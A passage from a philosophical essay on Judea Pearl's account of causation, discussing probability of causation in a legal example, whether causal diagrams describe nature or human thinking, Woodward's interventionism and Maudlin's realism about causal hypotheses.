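Pearl could reply that experiments can sometimes narrow down the answer. Suppose researchers assign the drug at random, and 60 in 100 patients die with it and 10 in 100 without it. Then about 10 of the 100 patients who took it would have died anyway. Even if all 10 are among the 60 who died, the other 50 would have lived without it. If all we know about Joe is that he was one of the 60, the probability that he would have lived without the drug is at least 50/60, or about 83%.

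This could be enough for a court. Pearl told Carroll that courts ask whether the victim would be alive "but for" the defendant's actions, and that the probability has to be above 50%. But when half of the patients die with the drug and half die without it, the trial results are consistent with any probability from 0 to 100%. Dawid's objection is strongest in cases like this, because any precise answer would come entirely from assumptions that the trial can't test.

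### Is the account about nature or about people?

Pearl's descriptions of his subject seem to conflict. In 2018 he wrote that causal relations "enjoy independent existence, oblivious to external interventions". But he told Carroll that he aims to capture how people think, not how nature is built, because he wants robots to communicate with us naturally.

We can partly reconcile these by distinguishing how something is represented from the thing itself. People may represent causes with something like a diagram, and a computer scientist may want to copy that format, but whether a particular diagram is correct can still depend on the world. When Carroll said there was a "clear fact of the matter" that the pressure moves the barometer and not the reverse, Pearl agreed.

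Causal relations could be real without being fundamental, so Pearl's remark that physics contains no causes doesn't rule out their existence. The equations of particle physics don't include hurricanes either, but hurricanes exist and knock down houses whatever anyone thinks about them.

Pearl also suggests why human thinking might be a guide to nature. He told Carroll that our causal judgments draw on knowledge that biological and social evolution have compiled over billions of years. He thinks babies are born with a craving to work out how their toys make noise, even if no one rewards them for it. That evolutionary history gives us some reason to trust people's judgments about things like falling objects, but much less reason to trust their judgments about cholesterol or entangled particles, which our ancestors never had to think about.

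The two aims still lead to different diagrams when people are wrong about causes. Maudlin retells a stock example about islanders who thought that fleas made people healthy, because healthy people had fleas and sick people didn't. In fact, fleas leave a body that has a fever. A robot that only had to think like the islanders would draw an arrow from fleas to health, while one that had to help them would draw an arrow from fever to fleas. Pearl proposes ways to test diagrams against data and experiments, which would make little sense if matching people's beliefs were enough. So the most plausible reading is that he wants to copy the form of human causal thinking, but thinks that which diagrams are right depends on the world.

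### Method and ordinary theory

In *Methodology, Ontology, and Interventionism*, Woodward (2014) defends interventionism as a contribution to method, not a theory of what causation ultimately is. He suggests that we can often turn questions about the ontology of causation into proposals about method.

Philosophers ask whether an absence, such as a gardener's failure to water a plant, can really cause anything. We could instead ask whether it is useful to count absences as causes. It probably is, because someone who wants to save the next plant needs to know that watering it would make a difference.

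Cartwright objects that interventionism is a form of operationalism, which ties the meaning of a claim to one procedure for testing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that interventionists can test causal claims in other ways, including with purely observational data. They hold that a causal claim is about what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone can carry it out.

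This is a fair reply, but it shows that even on the methodological reading, one has to believe there are facts about what would happen to the plant if someone watered it. Woodward just declines to say what those facts consist of.

In his review, Maudlin suggests a more straightforward kind of realism. Scientific theories generally postulate things we can't observe directly, and data never prove a theory. He thinks the same is true of causal hypotheses. Attempts to get rid of everything unobservable, such as behaviourism in psychology and positivism in physics, have failed, and he sees the ban on causal talk in statistics as another such attempt.

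He illustrates this with an imaginary finding that red cars have more accidents each year. Perhaps other drivers misjudge the speed of red objects, perhaps thrill-seekers like red, or perhaps people who buy red cars drive more. We can test the last explanation by counting accidents per mile instead of per year. Only the first explanation gives us a reason to avoid buying a red car.

Other theories also go beyond the data, so doing so is no special objection to causes. This comparison is most convincing when researchers can investigate the proposed mechanism separately, for example by testing how well people judge the speed of red objects. We have less reason to believe in an arrow that only represents some unknown process connecting two variables.

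### What each reading lets us do

How much this matters depends on what we want to use the framework for.

| Use | Mechanisms are real | The account describes how people think | The account is a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a treatment for a group | Works if the diagram is right | Works only if people's beliefs are right | Works if its predictions succeed |
| Deciding whether a drug killed Joe | Has an answer if something settled his fate | Tells us what people would conclude | Useful when data narrow down the answer |
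| Building a robot that can discuss causes with people | Helps the robot give correct answers | Helps it understand people, but it must also reason from effects to causes | Gives it a procedure to follow |

A health service choosing between treatments can use a causal Bayesian network. It has to believe that the treatments would keep working the same way if more people got them, but it can leave open whether the world is deterministic and what would have happened to any particular patient.

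A court needs more to decide whether the drug killed Joe. If the trial found 60 deaths per 100 patients with the drug and 10 per 100 without it, the court can reach a verdict without knowing which patients the drug was bound to kill. If the death rate was 50 per 100 in both groups, the verdict depends on whether something like a gene determined who would die. A juror who thinks the deaths were pure chance can say only that Joe would have had an even chance of living without the drug.
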